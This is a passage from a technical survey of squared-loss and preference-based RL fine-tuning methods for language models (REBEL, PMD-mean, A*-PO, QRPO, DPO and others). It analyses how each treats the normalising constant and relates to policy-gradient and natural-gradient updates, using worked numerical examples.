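where r̄ is the reference policy's mean reward. The variance does not involve b and is zero only at π*. The second term is zero when the policy has moved a certain distance from the reference, and b sets that distance. With the exact constant, π* is at the right distance and both terms vanish. A smaller b holds the policy closer to the reference, and a larger b pushes it further away.

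### Taking differences between responses

REBEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, removes the constant by subtraction. Two responses y and y′ to the same prompt share the same Z, so it disappears from the difference between their equations. The loss is

L_REBEL(π) = E[(β(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′)) − (r(y) − r(y′)))²].

If this loss is zero for every pair, β ℓ(y) − r(y) is the same number for all responses. Since probabilities sum to one, that number must be −β log Z, and the policy is π*. REBEL uses the latest policy as its reference, so an exact fit reproduces the mirror-descent update. It draws one response from the latest policy and the other from either that policy or a fixed dataset. Huang and colleagues show that if both responses come from the reference policy, the loss is exactly twice the variance term above. REBEL's treatment of Z therefore adds no bias.

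REBEL needs two responses per prompt, and each update has to process both together. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. REBEL's memory use peaked at 99% of the available memory, compared with 77% for their own method, which uses one response at a time.

A loss on differences between paired responses also constrains the policy less when the data are incomplete. Suppose that in the three-response example (reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 0, 1 and 2, β = 1) the data contain only pairs of A and B. The loss then fixes only the ratio of B's probability to A's, at 1.63, so the policy (0.0038, 0.0062, 0.99) has zero loss, as does π* = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). A loss on single responses with the correct log Z would fix A at 0.179 and B at 0.292, which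 leaves 0.529 for C even though C never appears in the data. With many unseen responses, it would fix only their total probability.

Matrenok and colleagues argue that losses on pairs often lower the probabilities of both responses, and that the lost probability moves to responses outside the data. They give this as a main reason to avoid differences. DPO and IPO, which train on preferences instead of rewards, also cancel the normalising constant Z by taking differences.

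### Using the mean reward

The next option is to keep single responses and replace β log Z by the mean reward r̄, estimated from a group of responses to the same prompt:

L_mean(π) = E[(β ℓ(y) − (r(y) − r̄))²].

The responses come from the latest policy, which also serves as the reference. Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 and K2 models made this objective popular. Xu, Lu and colleagues call it PMD-mean (PMD stands for policy mirror descent) in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026).

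The mean reward r̄ is never above β log Z, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For large β, β log Z exceeds r̄ by roughly the variance of the rewards divided by 2β. As β approaches zero, β log Z approaches the highest available reward, while r̄ does not change. In the example, r̄ is 0.7, and β log Z is 1.027 at β = 1 and 1.839 at β = 0.1.

The policy that minimises L_mean can be found exactly. Let ρ(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y), and minimise the loss over all probabilities that sum to one. The condition for a minimum is

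log ρ(y) + k ρ(y) = (r(y) − r̄)/β,

where k is the number that makes the sum correct. Without the term kρ(y), every log-ratio would equal its target, and the probabilities would add up to more than one. In the example, they would add up to 1.387. The exact solution would correct this by subtracting the same amount from every log-ratio, but L_mean subtracts an amount proportional to ρ(y), so the responses that gain most lose most of their target.

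Xu and colleagues write the solution as

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β − W(k · exp(Δ(y)/β))), with Δ(y) = r(y) − r̄.

Here W is the Lambert function, which maps z to the number w for which w · e^w = z. In the example, k ≈ 0.214 makes the probabilities sum to one.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target log-ratio, r − 0.7 | −0.700 | 0.300 | 1.300 |
| Fitted log-ratio | −0.796 | 0.071 | 0.816 |
| Shortfall, kρ | 0.096 | 0.229 | 0.483 |
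| Policy with the mean reward | 0.225 | 0.322 | 0.453 |
| Optimal policy π* | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |

The resulting policy is more conservative than π*, giving C a probability of 45% instead of 53%. Its penalised score is 1.014, against a maximum of 1.027. More data would not close this gap, because the calculation already uses the exact mean reward and every possible response. The loss is lower at this policy (0.067) than at π* (0.107).

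The decomposition from the start of this section explains why. With b = r̄, it becomes the formula that Huang and colleagues derive:

L_mean(π) = Var[β ℓ(y) − r(y)] + β² · KL(π_ref ‖ π)².

At π*, the variance is zero, but the squared KL divergence is 0.107. The fitted policy has a higher variance, 0.022, but a lower squared divergence, 0.046. The decomposition is also consistent with the Lambert solution. Averaging the condition for a minimum over π_ref gives k = KL(π_ref ‖ π), so k measures how far the fitted policy has moved from π_ref.

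Xu and colleagues also find a penalised objective that has the same solution:

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (βk/2) · χ²(π ‖ π_ref), where χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_ref[(ρ(y) − 1)²].

The χ² divergence grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it penalises large increases in probability much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the example, the χ² penalty has a weight of 0.107, and the χ² divergence falls from 0.748 at π* to 0.471 at the fitted policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* combines the same two penalties to prevent over-optimisation. In PMD-mean, the χ² penalty is a side effect, and its weight depends on the rewards.

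The side effect is strongest when success is rare. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1. If the reference policy is right 5% of the time, π* is right 99.9% of the time, while an exact PMD-mean round produces a policy that is right 57% of the time. If the reference policy is right half the time, π* is right more than 99.99% of the time and the PMD-mean policy 99.7%. Xu and colleagues argue that these smaller early steps help keep training stable.

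Lowering β does not always remove the bias. In the three-response example, as β approaches zero, π* gives C all the probability, while the PMD-mean solution approaches (0, 0.257, 0.743). In this limit, PMD-mean gives each response with above-average reward a probability proportional to π_ref(y) times its advantage, so B still receives some because its reward is above the mean of 0.7. If a second round used this solution as its reference, the mean would be 1.743 and B would be below average. Resetting the reference therefore matters more for PMD-mean than for an exact update.

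The mean reward does make the optimisation easier. Huang and colleagues show that if the policies and the reward share the same fixed features, as in the class that Foster and colleagues describe, the PMD-mean loss is convex in the weights, so every local minimum is global. This follows from the decomposition, because the variance is quadratic in the weights, and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is convex and never negative, so its square is also convex. With a larger b, the second term is no longer convex near the reference policy, because moving away from the reference at first reduces it.

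An earlier method, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), arrives at nearly the same objective from a different direction. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, use the advantage in place of the reward and then set Z to 1:

L_APA(π) = E[(log π(y) − log π_init(y) − A_old(y)/β)²].

Here π_init is the starting model, which stays the reference throughout, and A_old is the advantage under the latest policy, estimated with a critic. APA applies this loss to each token. If a whole response counts as one action, the first round of APA has the same solution as PMD-mean, because the latest policy is still the starting model and the advantage is r − r̄.

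Zhu and colleagues justify Z ≈ 1 by expanding the exponential. The average of exp(A/β) is about 1 plus the average of A/β, and the average advantage is zero. They assume that A/β is small compared with the log-probability of a token, but the expansion requires the stronger condition that A/β is small compared with 1. In the example, Z is 1.387 in the first round, and it changes as the latest policy improves and its mean reward rises. If the latest policy were already π*, Z would be 0.724, so the approximation would err in the opposite direction. The paper includes a theorem that the normalised optimal policy exactly minimises the APA loss, but this holds only if Z is exactly 1.

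### Estimating the constant from samples

The direct approach is to draw N responses from the reference policy and average the exponentials:

b̂ = β log((1/N) · Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/β)).

As N grows, this log-mean-exponential approaches β log Z. For any finite N it is too low on average, because the logarithm of an estimate averages less than the logarithm of the true value. In the three-response example with β = 1, b̂ averages about 0.84 with two draws and 0.98 with eight, while the true value is 1.027.

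With small β and rare success, individual estimates of β log Z can be far worse than the average bias suggests. For example, with a 5% success rate and β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.70. Eight draws all fail with probability 66%, and the estimate is then 0. Since the loss divides by β to set log-ratios, the target log-ratio is off by 7, a factor of about 1,100 in probability. The sample mean reward is also 0 in that event, but its true value is 0.05, so its error shifts the target log-ratio by only 0.5. The mean is still a biased substitute for β log Z, however many samples are drawn. Xu and colleagues find more generally that the log-mean-exponential becomes reliable only once the number of draws exceeds roughly one over the success rate, whereas the mean reward tolerates small groups. In their training runs, the version with the estimated constant was highly unstable.

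A*-PO, the method of Brantley and colleagues, pays for the samples in advance. It first draws N = 8 responses per training prompt from the starting model and stores b̂ for each prompt. This stage needs no gradients, so fast generation software can run it in parallel. The second stage draws one new response per prompt from the latest policy and minimises

E[(β ℓ(y) − (r(y) − b̂))²],

with the starting model as a fixed reference. The name comes from the target: β log Z is the highest attainable value of J_β, so r − β log Z is the reward minus the optimal value, or the optimal advantage, written A*. If all eight stored responses are wrong, b̂ is 0 whatever the value of β, and the method has an option to drop such prompts.

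In practice, A*-PO uses β = 0.5 for the estimate and β = 0.001 for the regression. The larger value makes the estimate smoother but changes the quantity being estimated, since b̂ approaches the mean reward as its β grows and the best reward among the N draws as its β shrinks. Suppose half of all answers are correct. The constant that matches β = 0.001 is 0.999, but the one computed with β = 0.5 is about 0.72. The target log-ratio for a correct answer is then (1 − 0.72)/0.001, or about 280. Correct answers as a group can at most double in probability, so the policy cannot come close to fitting these targets.

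Brantley and colleagues varied N and the β in the estimate on a 3-billion-parameter model. The regression loss kept falling as N rose from 1 to 32, but accuracy on mathematics problems levelled off at about N = 8. Accuracy also improved as they lowered this β from infinity towards 1/8. They suggest that a lower β would set the constant near a reward that the model cannot realistically reach.

SPO uses the same kind of estimate and also keeps the starting model as its reference, according to Huang and colleagues. OAPL, a 2026 method, estimates the constant from a group of G responses and then fits the policy to those same responses. An older copy of the model generates them and serves as the reference:

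L_OAPL(π) = E[(1/G) · Σ_i (β ℓ(y_i) − (r(y_i) − b̂))²].

Reusing the group saves samples, but each response then helps set its own constant. In the three-response example with groups of two, the constant averages 1.60 for C, the best response, and 0.47 for A. The average targets for A, B and C are −0.47, 0.07 and 0.40, so the gap between A and C shrinks from 2 to 0.87.

Sakhi and colleagues prove that if the policy met these average targets exactly, its probabilities would add up to at most one. In the example, they add up to 0.93. The fit must therefore raise the ratios until the probabilities add up to one, which corresponds to a negative k in the condition for a minimum, and it raises the largest ratios most. They describe the result as more aggressive than the exponential formula, and as unstable because a small error in a target can change a ratio greatly.

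"More aggressive" here is relative to the exponential formula with the same average targets, not to π*. The example's solution is (0.325, 0.345, 0.330), which is far more cautious than π* because the shrunken gaps outweigh the negative k. Sakhi and colleagues treat A*-PO and OAPL together, but the argument applies only when a response contributes to its own constant. A*-PO computes b̂ from separate responses, so its constant is too low on average, which makes the policy more cautious.

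OAPL's implementation also uses a larger β for the estimate than for the regression, which moves the constant towards the mean reward. Sakhi and colleagues propose getting this caution directly by using r(y) − r̄ + β as the target. Because the probabilities cannot all rise together, adding β to every target makes the fit settle closer to the reference. In the example, with the exact mean reward, this target gives probabilities of (0.332, 0.334, 0.334). In their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, training with this target remained stable at β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL became unstable at small β. However, they ran OAPL with a single β, without the larger second one that normally stabilises it.

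### Learning the constant

A program can also treat the constant as something to learn. DRO, which Richemond and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a value function V alongside the policy, as Matrenok and colleagues describe. V takes a prompt and returns one number, and the two networks minimise a joint loss:

L_DRO(π, V) = E_μ[(β ℓ(y) − r(x, y) + V(x))²].

Minimising the loss jointly over the policy and V(x) gives π*. If the loss is zero for every response, the policy's probabilities can sum to one only if V(x) = β log Z(x), which makes the policy π*. Before the policy reaches π*, the best V(x) is the average of r − β ℓ over the responses to that prompt. This average starts at the mean reward, because all log-ratios are zero when the policy equals the reference, and reaches β log Z(x) at π*. In the example it rises from 0.7 to 1.027, so a learned constant removes the bias of PMD-mean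 as training proceeds.

Substituting the best V(x) into the DRO loss leaves the variance of β ℓ − r, which is half the REBEL loss on pairs from the same data, so learning the constant perfectly is equivalent to cancelling it. DRO's practical advantage is that it needs only one response per prompt.

With only one response per prompt, however, the data cannot separate the normalising constant from the policy. If V(x) equals the reward of the recorded response, the loss is zero even though the policy has not moved from the reference. V therefore has to generalise across prompts, and wherever it is wrong, the policy is trained towards a wrong target. Training V and the policy together also takes more memory and tuning. Matrenok and colleagues argue that DRO gives up the simplicity and stability that make regression attractive, though they did not test it against their own method.

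The extra network is unnecessary when each prompt has several responses. Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony, which Xu and colleagues describe, replaces V(x) with the average of r − β ℓ over the prompt's responses and holds that average fixed while computing the gradient.

### Changing the reward so that the constant is known

QRPO, the method of Matrenok and colleagues, keeps single responses and an exact constant by changing the reward. It replaces r(y) with its quantile among the reference policy's responses:

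q(y) = the probability that a response from π_ref has a reward of at most r(y).

A response that scores at least as well as 90% of the reference responses gets q = 0.9, whatever the original scale. If the rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for any prompt and any reward model. The normalising constant is then an elementary integral:

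Z_q = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The loss is the original one with q in place of r:

L_QRPO(π) = E_μ[(β ℓ(y) − q(y) + β log Z_q)²].

At β = 0.1, β log Z_q is 0.77, so the optimal policy raises the probability of responses above the 77th percentile and lowers the rest. The best response becomes about ten times as likely as under the reference policy. In general, the largest possible increase is a factor of about 1/β when β is small. The KL weight β therefore has the same effect on every prompt, which is not true with raw rewards.

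However, the solution is optimal for a different objective from the original one. Quantiles depend only on the order of the rewards, so a response that is slightly better than all others and one that is vastly better both get q = 1. Matrenok and colleagues let developers restore some of the shape of the original rewards by using any function f of the quantile as the reward. The normalising constant is then ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt. With f(t) = log t, the optimal policy is exactly equivalent to drawing 1/β + 1 responses and keeping the best, which is the best of 11 for β = 0.1. They report that this choice performed slightly worse than the plain quantile in preliminary experiments.

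The quantile is unknown, so the program estimates it as the fraction of n reference responses that score no higher than the given response. This estimate is correct on average, and zero-mean error in the target does not change which policy minimises the expected squared loss, so a small n adds noise but no bias. For a response near the median and n = 20, the typical error is about 0.11, which shifts the target log-ratio by about 1.1 at β = 0.1. An estimate of Z for normally distributed rewards would have a far larger error.

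Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. More reference responses steadily improved the result when the training responses came from the reference model. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses were enough, because most of the stronger model's responses beat nearly everything the reference model produced.

The formula for Z_q also requires continuous rewards. In the three-response example, the quantiles are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At β = 1 the true constant is 2.036, but the formula gives 1.718. With pass/fail rewards, a correct answer has q = 1 and a wrong one has q = 1 − p, where p is the reference policy's success rate, so the constant depends on p and differs from prompt to prompt. Matrenok and colleagues therefore estimate the constant from samples when rewards have only a few possible values.

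## When a regression step equals a policy-gradient or natural-gradient step

With an exact normalising constant, the squared losses above and the penalised objective J_β have the same solution, π*. Training a large model rarely reaches π*, so it also matters whether the two kinds of objective move the model in the same direction. That depends on how completely training solves the regression on each batch of responses. A single gradient step on fresh samples is a policy-gradient step. Solving the regression completely gives a natural-gradient step with a linear approximation of the model, or a round of mirror descent with the model itself.

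### One step on fresh samples

Fix a prompt and write f(y) = r(y) − β ℓ(y) for the penalised reward, where ℓ(y) is the log-ratio. At π*, f has the same value, β log Z, for every response. One can therefore look for π* by minimising half the variance of f over responses from a behaviour policy μ:

L_μ(π) = ½ Var_μ[f(y)].

REBEL's loss is four times this if both of its responses come from μ. To find the gradient, hold μ fixed. Only the log-ratio depends on the parameters, so ∇f(y) = −β ∇log π(y), and the derivative of half a variance is a covariance:

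∇L_μ = Cov_μ(f, ∇f) = −β · (E_μ[f ∇log π] − E_μ[f] · E_μ[∇log π]).

Now let the responses come from the current policy, so that μ = π. The average of ∇log π under π is zero, the second product vanishes, and

∇L_μ = −β · E_π[f ∇log π] = −β ∇J_β.

A descent step of size α on the squared loss is thus an ascent step of size αβ on the penalised objective, whether or not the policy class contains π*. Because the step size scales with β, a learning rate that suits β = 1 gives steps a thousand times smaller at β = 0.001, unless the optimiser rescales gradients, as Adam does.

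Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, build a method called AGRO on this loss. Their gradient estimate subtracts from each response's f the average f of the other responses to the same prompt, much as RLOO does with rewards. With two responses, the estimated ascent direction is proportional to

(f(y) − f(y′)) · (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)).

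Tang and colleagues note its resemblance to Contrastive Policy Gradient, which Flet-Berliac and colleagues introduced in 2024.

In REBEL, the reference is the policy that generated the batch, so every log-ratio is zero at the first step and f equals the reward. The direction becomes (r(y) − r(y′)) · (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)), which is RLOO's reward gradient for two responses, up to a constant. The two gradients match for every pair of samples as well as on average. If a developer took one step per batch and then reset the reference, REBEL would be RLOO without a KL penalty, and β would only scale the step.

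The normalising constant b also drops out of the first step. The single-response loss ½E_μ[(f(y) − b)²] has gradient −β E_μ[(f − b) ∇log π]. On fresh samples, μ = π, so the term in b vanishes because E_π[∇log π] = 0, just as a baseline term does. A wrong b therefore cannot bias a step on data that the current policy has just produced, though it does change the minimiser of the loss on fixed data.

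These results assume that the gradient omits the parameters' effect on which responses are sampled, as automatic differentiation does by default. Tang and colleagues also derive the full gradient, which adds the term ½E_π[(f − E_π[f])² ∇log π]. In the three-response example (reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 0, 1 and 2, β = 1), this changes the first descent step from (−0.35, 0.09, 0.26) to (−0.32, 0.17, 0.15). Response B now gains slightly more than C, because sampling extremes less often can reduce the variance, and C is an extreme. The full gradient is still zero at π*, but descent takes a different path to it.

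### Why the squared log-ratio works

*f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) gives a general theory of why differentiating half the squared log-ratio yields the correct gradient of the KL divergence.

Let Δ(y) = log(π(y)/π*(y)). Since J_β = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), maximising J_β means minimising KL(π ‖ π*), whose gradient is

∇KL(π ‖ π*) = E_π[Δ(y) ∇log π(y)].

If a program applies a loss h to Δ for each sampled response, automatic differentiation returns h′(Δ) ∇log π(y). To match the policy gradient on average, h′(Δ) must equal Δ plus a constant, which is allowed because a constant times ∇log π(y) averages to zero. If the loss also has its minimum at Δ = 0, it must be ½Δ². Using the plain log-ratio as the loss gives h′ = 1, so its gradient averages to zero.

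Fawkes and Hartford show that other convex losses on Δ correspond in the same way to other divergences. For example, h(Δ) = Δ + e^(−Δ) − 1 gives the gradient of KL(π* ‖ π), with the two policies swapped. With π_ref in place of π*, this is the k3 estimate in GRPO, which is why using k3 in the loss penalises KL(π_ref ‖ π). Each of these losses is still minimised at π* on data from another policy, provided the data cover π*. The choice of loss changes the path training takes and, if the model cannot represent π*, the policy it converges to. The loss for KL(π* ‖ π) heavily penalises a policy for missing responses that π* would give, so it is useful when developers want varied outputs.

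### Earlier forms of the same idea

Reinforcement-learning researchers worked with these losses before anyone applied them to language models. Path consistency learning, which Nachum and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from a relation that the optimal policy satisfies along any sequence of actions. With a KL penalty, and with V standing for the best attainable penalised reward from a given point, the relation for a stretch of text is

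V(start) − V(end) = reward along the way − β · (sum of the tokens' log-ratios).

The method squares the difference between the two sides of the relation and minimises it over the policy and V together. Because the relation holds along any path, the data can come from any policy. If the path is a whole response with its reward at the end, the relation reduces to V(x) = r(x, y) − β ℓ(y), and the loss becomes the DRO loss.

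In the same year, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel proved an equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q-learning. Soft Q-learning fits a value Q to each action by least squares and uses the policy proportional to π_ref · exp(Q/β). For whole responses, every such Q has the form V + β ℓ(y), where V is one number per prompt. The gradient of its squared error on fresh samples splits into two parts:

∇ ½E_π[(V + β ℓ(y) − r(y))²] = −β ∇J_β + (V − E_π[f]) ∇V.

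The gradient of the regression loss has two parts. One is the penalised policy gradient, and the other trains the value function V to predict the average penalised reward. A value-based method and a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline can therefore make the same updates if both methods use the same weights for the two parts.

Trajectory balance came from work on GFlowNets, networks that build an object such as a molecule step by step and aim to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. As Fawkes and Hartford describe it, the loss squares the violation of an equation linking the probability of building the object, the probability of taking it apart again along the same path, and a learned normalising constant. A text has only one left-to-right order of construction, so the probability of retracing the path is 1. With π_ref · exp(r/β) as the target, the loss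 is

(log Z + ℓ(y) − r(y)/β)²,

the regression loss on single responses divided by β². A variant called VarGrad replaces log Z by the batch average of r/β − ℓ. The mean reward in the Kimi models' objective agrees with VarGrad's constant (multiplied by β) for as long as the policy has not moved from the one that generated the batch, because ℓ is then zero.

### Preferences in place of rewards

The identity for fresh samples also covers a method that uses no reward. IPO trains on preference pairs with the loss

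(ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l) − 1/(2β))²,

where y_w is the preferred response. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, study a version that draws both responses from the current policy and has a preference model label them.

Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that the judge prefers y. In a squared loss, only the average target affects the expected gradient. For ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′), the target is 1/(2β) with probability p and −1/(2β) otherwise, so it averages (p(y ≻ y′) − ½)/β. Averaging over y′ as well turns p(y ≻ y′) into p(y ≻ π), the rate at which y beats responses from the current policy. Everything that depends on y′ alone multiplies E_π[∇log π(y)] and vanishes. The expected gradient is

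−(4/β) · E_π[(p(y ≻ π) − β ℓ(y)) ∇log π(y)].

The expectation is a penalised policy gradient with the win rate against the current policy as the reward. In game theory, this is self-play: the policy improves against a frozen copy of itself, and the copy then catches up. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the gradient is zero only at the Nash equilibrium of the penalised game, where neither player can gain by changing policy. The equilibrium satisfies

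π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π)/β),

with π on both sides, so unlike π* it has no closed form.

The argument depends on the squared loss. DPO's logistic loss replaces the difference in log-ratios with σ(β(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′))), so the contributions of y and y′ no longer separate. Calandriello and colleagues find that, with only two possible responses, the equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if the judge is indifferent between them. But if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the usual π* is a stationary point of online DPO.

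### Solving the linearised fit

Least squares and the natural gradient have been connected since the early 2000s. Sutton and colleagues had shown in 2000 how to replace unknown advantages by fitted ones without biasing the policy gradient. The fitted function has to be a weighted sum of the entries of ∇log π(y), with weights w that minimise

E_π[(wᵀ∇log π(y) − A(y))²].

Compatible function approximation fits the advantage A with a linear function of the score, wᵀ∇log π, by minimizing the mean squared error under π. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives F w = E_π[A ∇log π] = g, where F is the Fisher matrix and g is the gradient of the mean reward. So w = F⁻¹g, which is the natural gradient. Kakade used this least-squares result.

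REBEL's loss leads to almost the same problem. Let π_t, the latest policy, be the reference, and let the parameters change by d. To first order, the log-ratio is ℓ(y) ≈ dᵀ∇log π_t(y). Gauss–Newton, a standard method for nonlinear least squares, puts this straight-line approximation into the loss and solves the resulting linear problem exactly. Writing v for ∇log π_t(y) − ∇log π_t(y′), it minimises

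E[(β dᵀv − (r(y) − r(y′)))²],

and the solution satisfies

β · E[v vᵀ] d = E[v · (r(y) − r(y′))].

If both responses come from π_t, the cross terms vanish, because they are independent and ∇log π_t averages to zero. The left side becomes 2βF d and the right side 2g, so

d = (1/β) F⁻¹ g.

One Gauss–Newton step is a natural-gradient step of size 1/β. Gao and colleagues prove a more general version in which the second response may come from another distribution μ. The Fisher matrix and the gradient are then both averages over an even mixture of π_t and μ, with advantages still measured against π_t. In general, this is the ordinary natural gradient only if μ = π_t, unless the policy class can fit the rewards exactly, in which case that fit is the best on any data.

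The result does not mean that REBEL takes natural-gradient steps in practice. Gao and colleagues trained their models with AdamW, which uses only first derivatives, and one of their aims was to avoid the Fisher matrix. They remark that REBEL improves on RLOO by correcting its gradient with the Fisher matrix, but this applies to the solution of the linearised problem, and a few AdamW steps may end far from that solution.

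The linear approximation also has to be accurate. For policies that multiply π_ref by the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features, differences in log-ratio are linear in the weights, so the approximation is exact. Huang and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of the same features, with weights θ*, minimising REBEL's loss on fresh pairs adds θ*/β to the policy's weights, as a natural-gradient step does. They say the connection is precise only in this setting. If the constant is the mean reward, a nonlinear correction remains even in this setting.

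For a neural network, the error of the linear approximation grows with the size of the requested change. With pass/fail rewards, the target log-ratios for a correct and a wrong answer differ by 1/β, so the requested change is 1 at β = 1 and 1,000 at β = 0.001. A change of 1,000 is far outside the range where the network is approximately linear.

### Solving the fit completely

If REBEL's loss reaches zero for every pair of responses, the new policy is the mirror-descent update, so the guarantees for an exact mirror-descent step apply.

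The condition requires an exact fit for every response, including those that training never samples. Gao and colleagues call this "an extremely strong condition" and doubt that ordinary supervised learning can meet it. Their convergence theorem assumes only that the average error is small on the kind of data used in training.

The three-response example shows how the three kinds of update are related. Suppose the batch is large enough to represent the reference policy exactly, and that we take repeated gradient steps of size 1 on L_μ without drawing new responses.

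| Gradient steps on the batch | Total change in the logits | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.35, 0.09, 0.26) | (0.375, 0.349, 0.276) |
| 5 | (−0.87, 0.10, 0.77) | (0.215, 0.343, 0.442) |
| 20 | (−1.00, 0.00, 1.00) | (0.179, 0.293, 0.527) |

The first row of the table is the plain policy gradient. By the last row, the total change has become the natural gradient, and the policy agrees with π* = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to within 0.002. This happens because, with one logit per response, the loss is a quadratic function whose curvature is the Fisher matrix F of the data. Its first gradient is F times the remaining error in the logits, and fully minimising the loss undoes the multiplication by F. The number of steps per batch therefore determines whether a regression method behaves more like a policy gradient or more like mirror descent. According to Huang and colleagues, one to four gradient steps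 per batch are common in practice, which is close to the policy-gradient end. These steps may use an adaptive optimiser, so the table is a guide to the direction of the effect but not its size.

### What changes when the data are not fresh

The second step on a batch already differs from a policy-gradient step. After the first step in the table, the policy is (0.375, 0.349, 0.276), but the data still come from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The second regression step is (−0.223, 0.034, 0.189). With new samples from the updated policy and the same reference, it would be (−0.217, −0.007, 0.224), which raises C more because C appears more often in the new samples.

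For any behaviour policy μ, and with one logit per response, the descent direction for L_μ, divided by β, is

μ(y) · (f(y) − E_μ[f]).

If the data contain all three responses equally often, the first step is (−0.33, 0, 0.33) instead of (−0.35, 0.09, 0.26). The minimiser is still π*, because for any positive weights on the responses, the variance of f is zero only if f is constant.

In this case the mismatch is an advantage, because the step is one third of the natural gradient (−1, 0, 1), so a single plain step of size 3 reaches π*. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) uses the same property for the preference game. In its generalised IPO loss, the distribution of pairs determines a matrix that multiplies the error in the logits, but it doesn't change where the error is zero. With uniform pairs, multiplying by this matrix is the same as multiplying by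 a single number, and ordinary gradient steps carry out the exact update that the paper's theory requires.

Nobody can sample uniformly from all possible texts, and nearly all of them would be gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues sample from the current model. They use a temperature of 2, which flattens the model's next-token probabilities, and restrict each choice to the ten most likely tokens. This sampling covers more responses than normal sampling but is not uniform, so the equivalence is exact in their theory but only approximate in their language-model experiments.

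A policy gradient has no comparable protection against old data. Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on a small problem with a table of adjustable probabilities, drawing all responses from the reference policy. AGRO converged to π*, but a policy gradient with the exact gradient of the KL penalty and no importance weights did not.

In the three-response example, the reward part of the policy gradient pushes A's logit down by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 at every step, because A still makes up half the data. The penalty pushes the logit up in proportion to A's current probability, so its effect weakens as A becomes rare. The policy's penalised score first rises to about 0.99, then falls as A's probability approaches zero. The squared loss weights both parts by how often A occurs in the data, and they balance at π*. Importance weights would also correct the policy gradient, but they would make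 it noisier.

A wrong normalising constant is harmless on fresh samples but causes an error on old ones. The following table gives the end point of small, exact gradient steps at β = 1, with the reference fixed.

| Objective | New responses at every step | All responses from the reference policy | Penalised score with old responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss on pairs | π* | π* | 1.027 |
| Squared loss with the mean reward 0.7 as the constant | π* | (0.225, 0.322, 0.453) | 1.014 |
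| Policy gradient with exact KL penalty, no importance weights | π* | (0, 0.516, 0.484) | 0.776 |

These end points assume unlimited data that include every response.

### When the model cannot represent the target

If no policy in the class equals π*, the squared loss cannot reach zero, and its minimiser depends on the data. This applies to the restricted model from the first example, which must keep the probabilities of B and C in the ratio 3 to 2. Its best policy, (0.198, 0.481, 0.321), has a penalised score of 0.927. Regression finds this policy if it draws new responses at every step, because each step then follows the gradient of J_β.

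The restricted model can adjust only the log-ratio of B and C together against A. On a fixed dataset, the pairwise loss sets this log-ratio to the average reward of the B and C responses. If B and C appear in the model's own ratio, the average is 1.4, which gives the best policy. If the dataset contains nine Cs for every B, the average is 1.9 and the fitted policy is (0.130, 0.522, 0.348), with a score of 0.911. This average weights the rewards as if the model produced mostly C when it produces either, which it cannot do. Treating Z exactly removes the bias from a wrong constant but not this error, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not remove it either.

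## When training directly on preference pairs reaches the optimum

The regression methods above need a reward for every response. Developers who have only a fixed set of human comparisons can either train a reward model first, as in two-stage RLHF, or fit the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO, the best-known direct method, has the same optimum as the two-stage procedure if the policy class contains that optimum and the comparisons link all the responses that matter. Whether that optimum is the right policy also depends on whether the Bradley–Terry model accurately describes human preferences.

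### DPO as maximum likelihood

Rafailov and colleagues start from the log form of the optimal policy, r(y) = β ℓ(y) + β log Z, where ℓ(y) is again the log-ratio. They substitute it for the reward in the Bradley–Terry model, where Z cancels as it does in REBEL:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β ℓ(y_w) − β ℓ(y_l)).

DPO chooses the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β(ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l)))].

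This is the usual reward-model loss with the implicit reward β ℓ(y) in place of r(y). Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution rules out no preferences that a reward model could represent. For any reward r, the implicit reward of its optimal policy is r − β log Z, which differs from r only by a constant for each prompt and so predicts the same choices.

A reward model and a DPO policy trained on the same pairs therefore maximise the same likelihood, expressed in different variables. This is the main argument for treating the two routes as equivalent, and in one case the equivalence is exact even for a small dataset. Liu and colleagues explain that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. If the policy multiplies π_ref by the exponential of a weighted sum of the same features, DPO is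 the same logistic regression, and the policy's weights are the reward's weights divided by β. Solving the second stage of RLHF exactly with that reward would give the same policy.

The gradient of the loss shows how training settles:

∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(β(ℓ(y_l) − ℓ(y_w))) · (∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l))].

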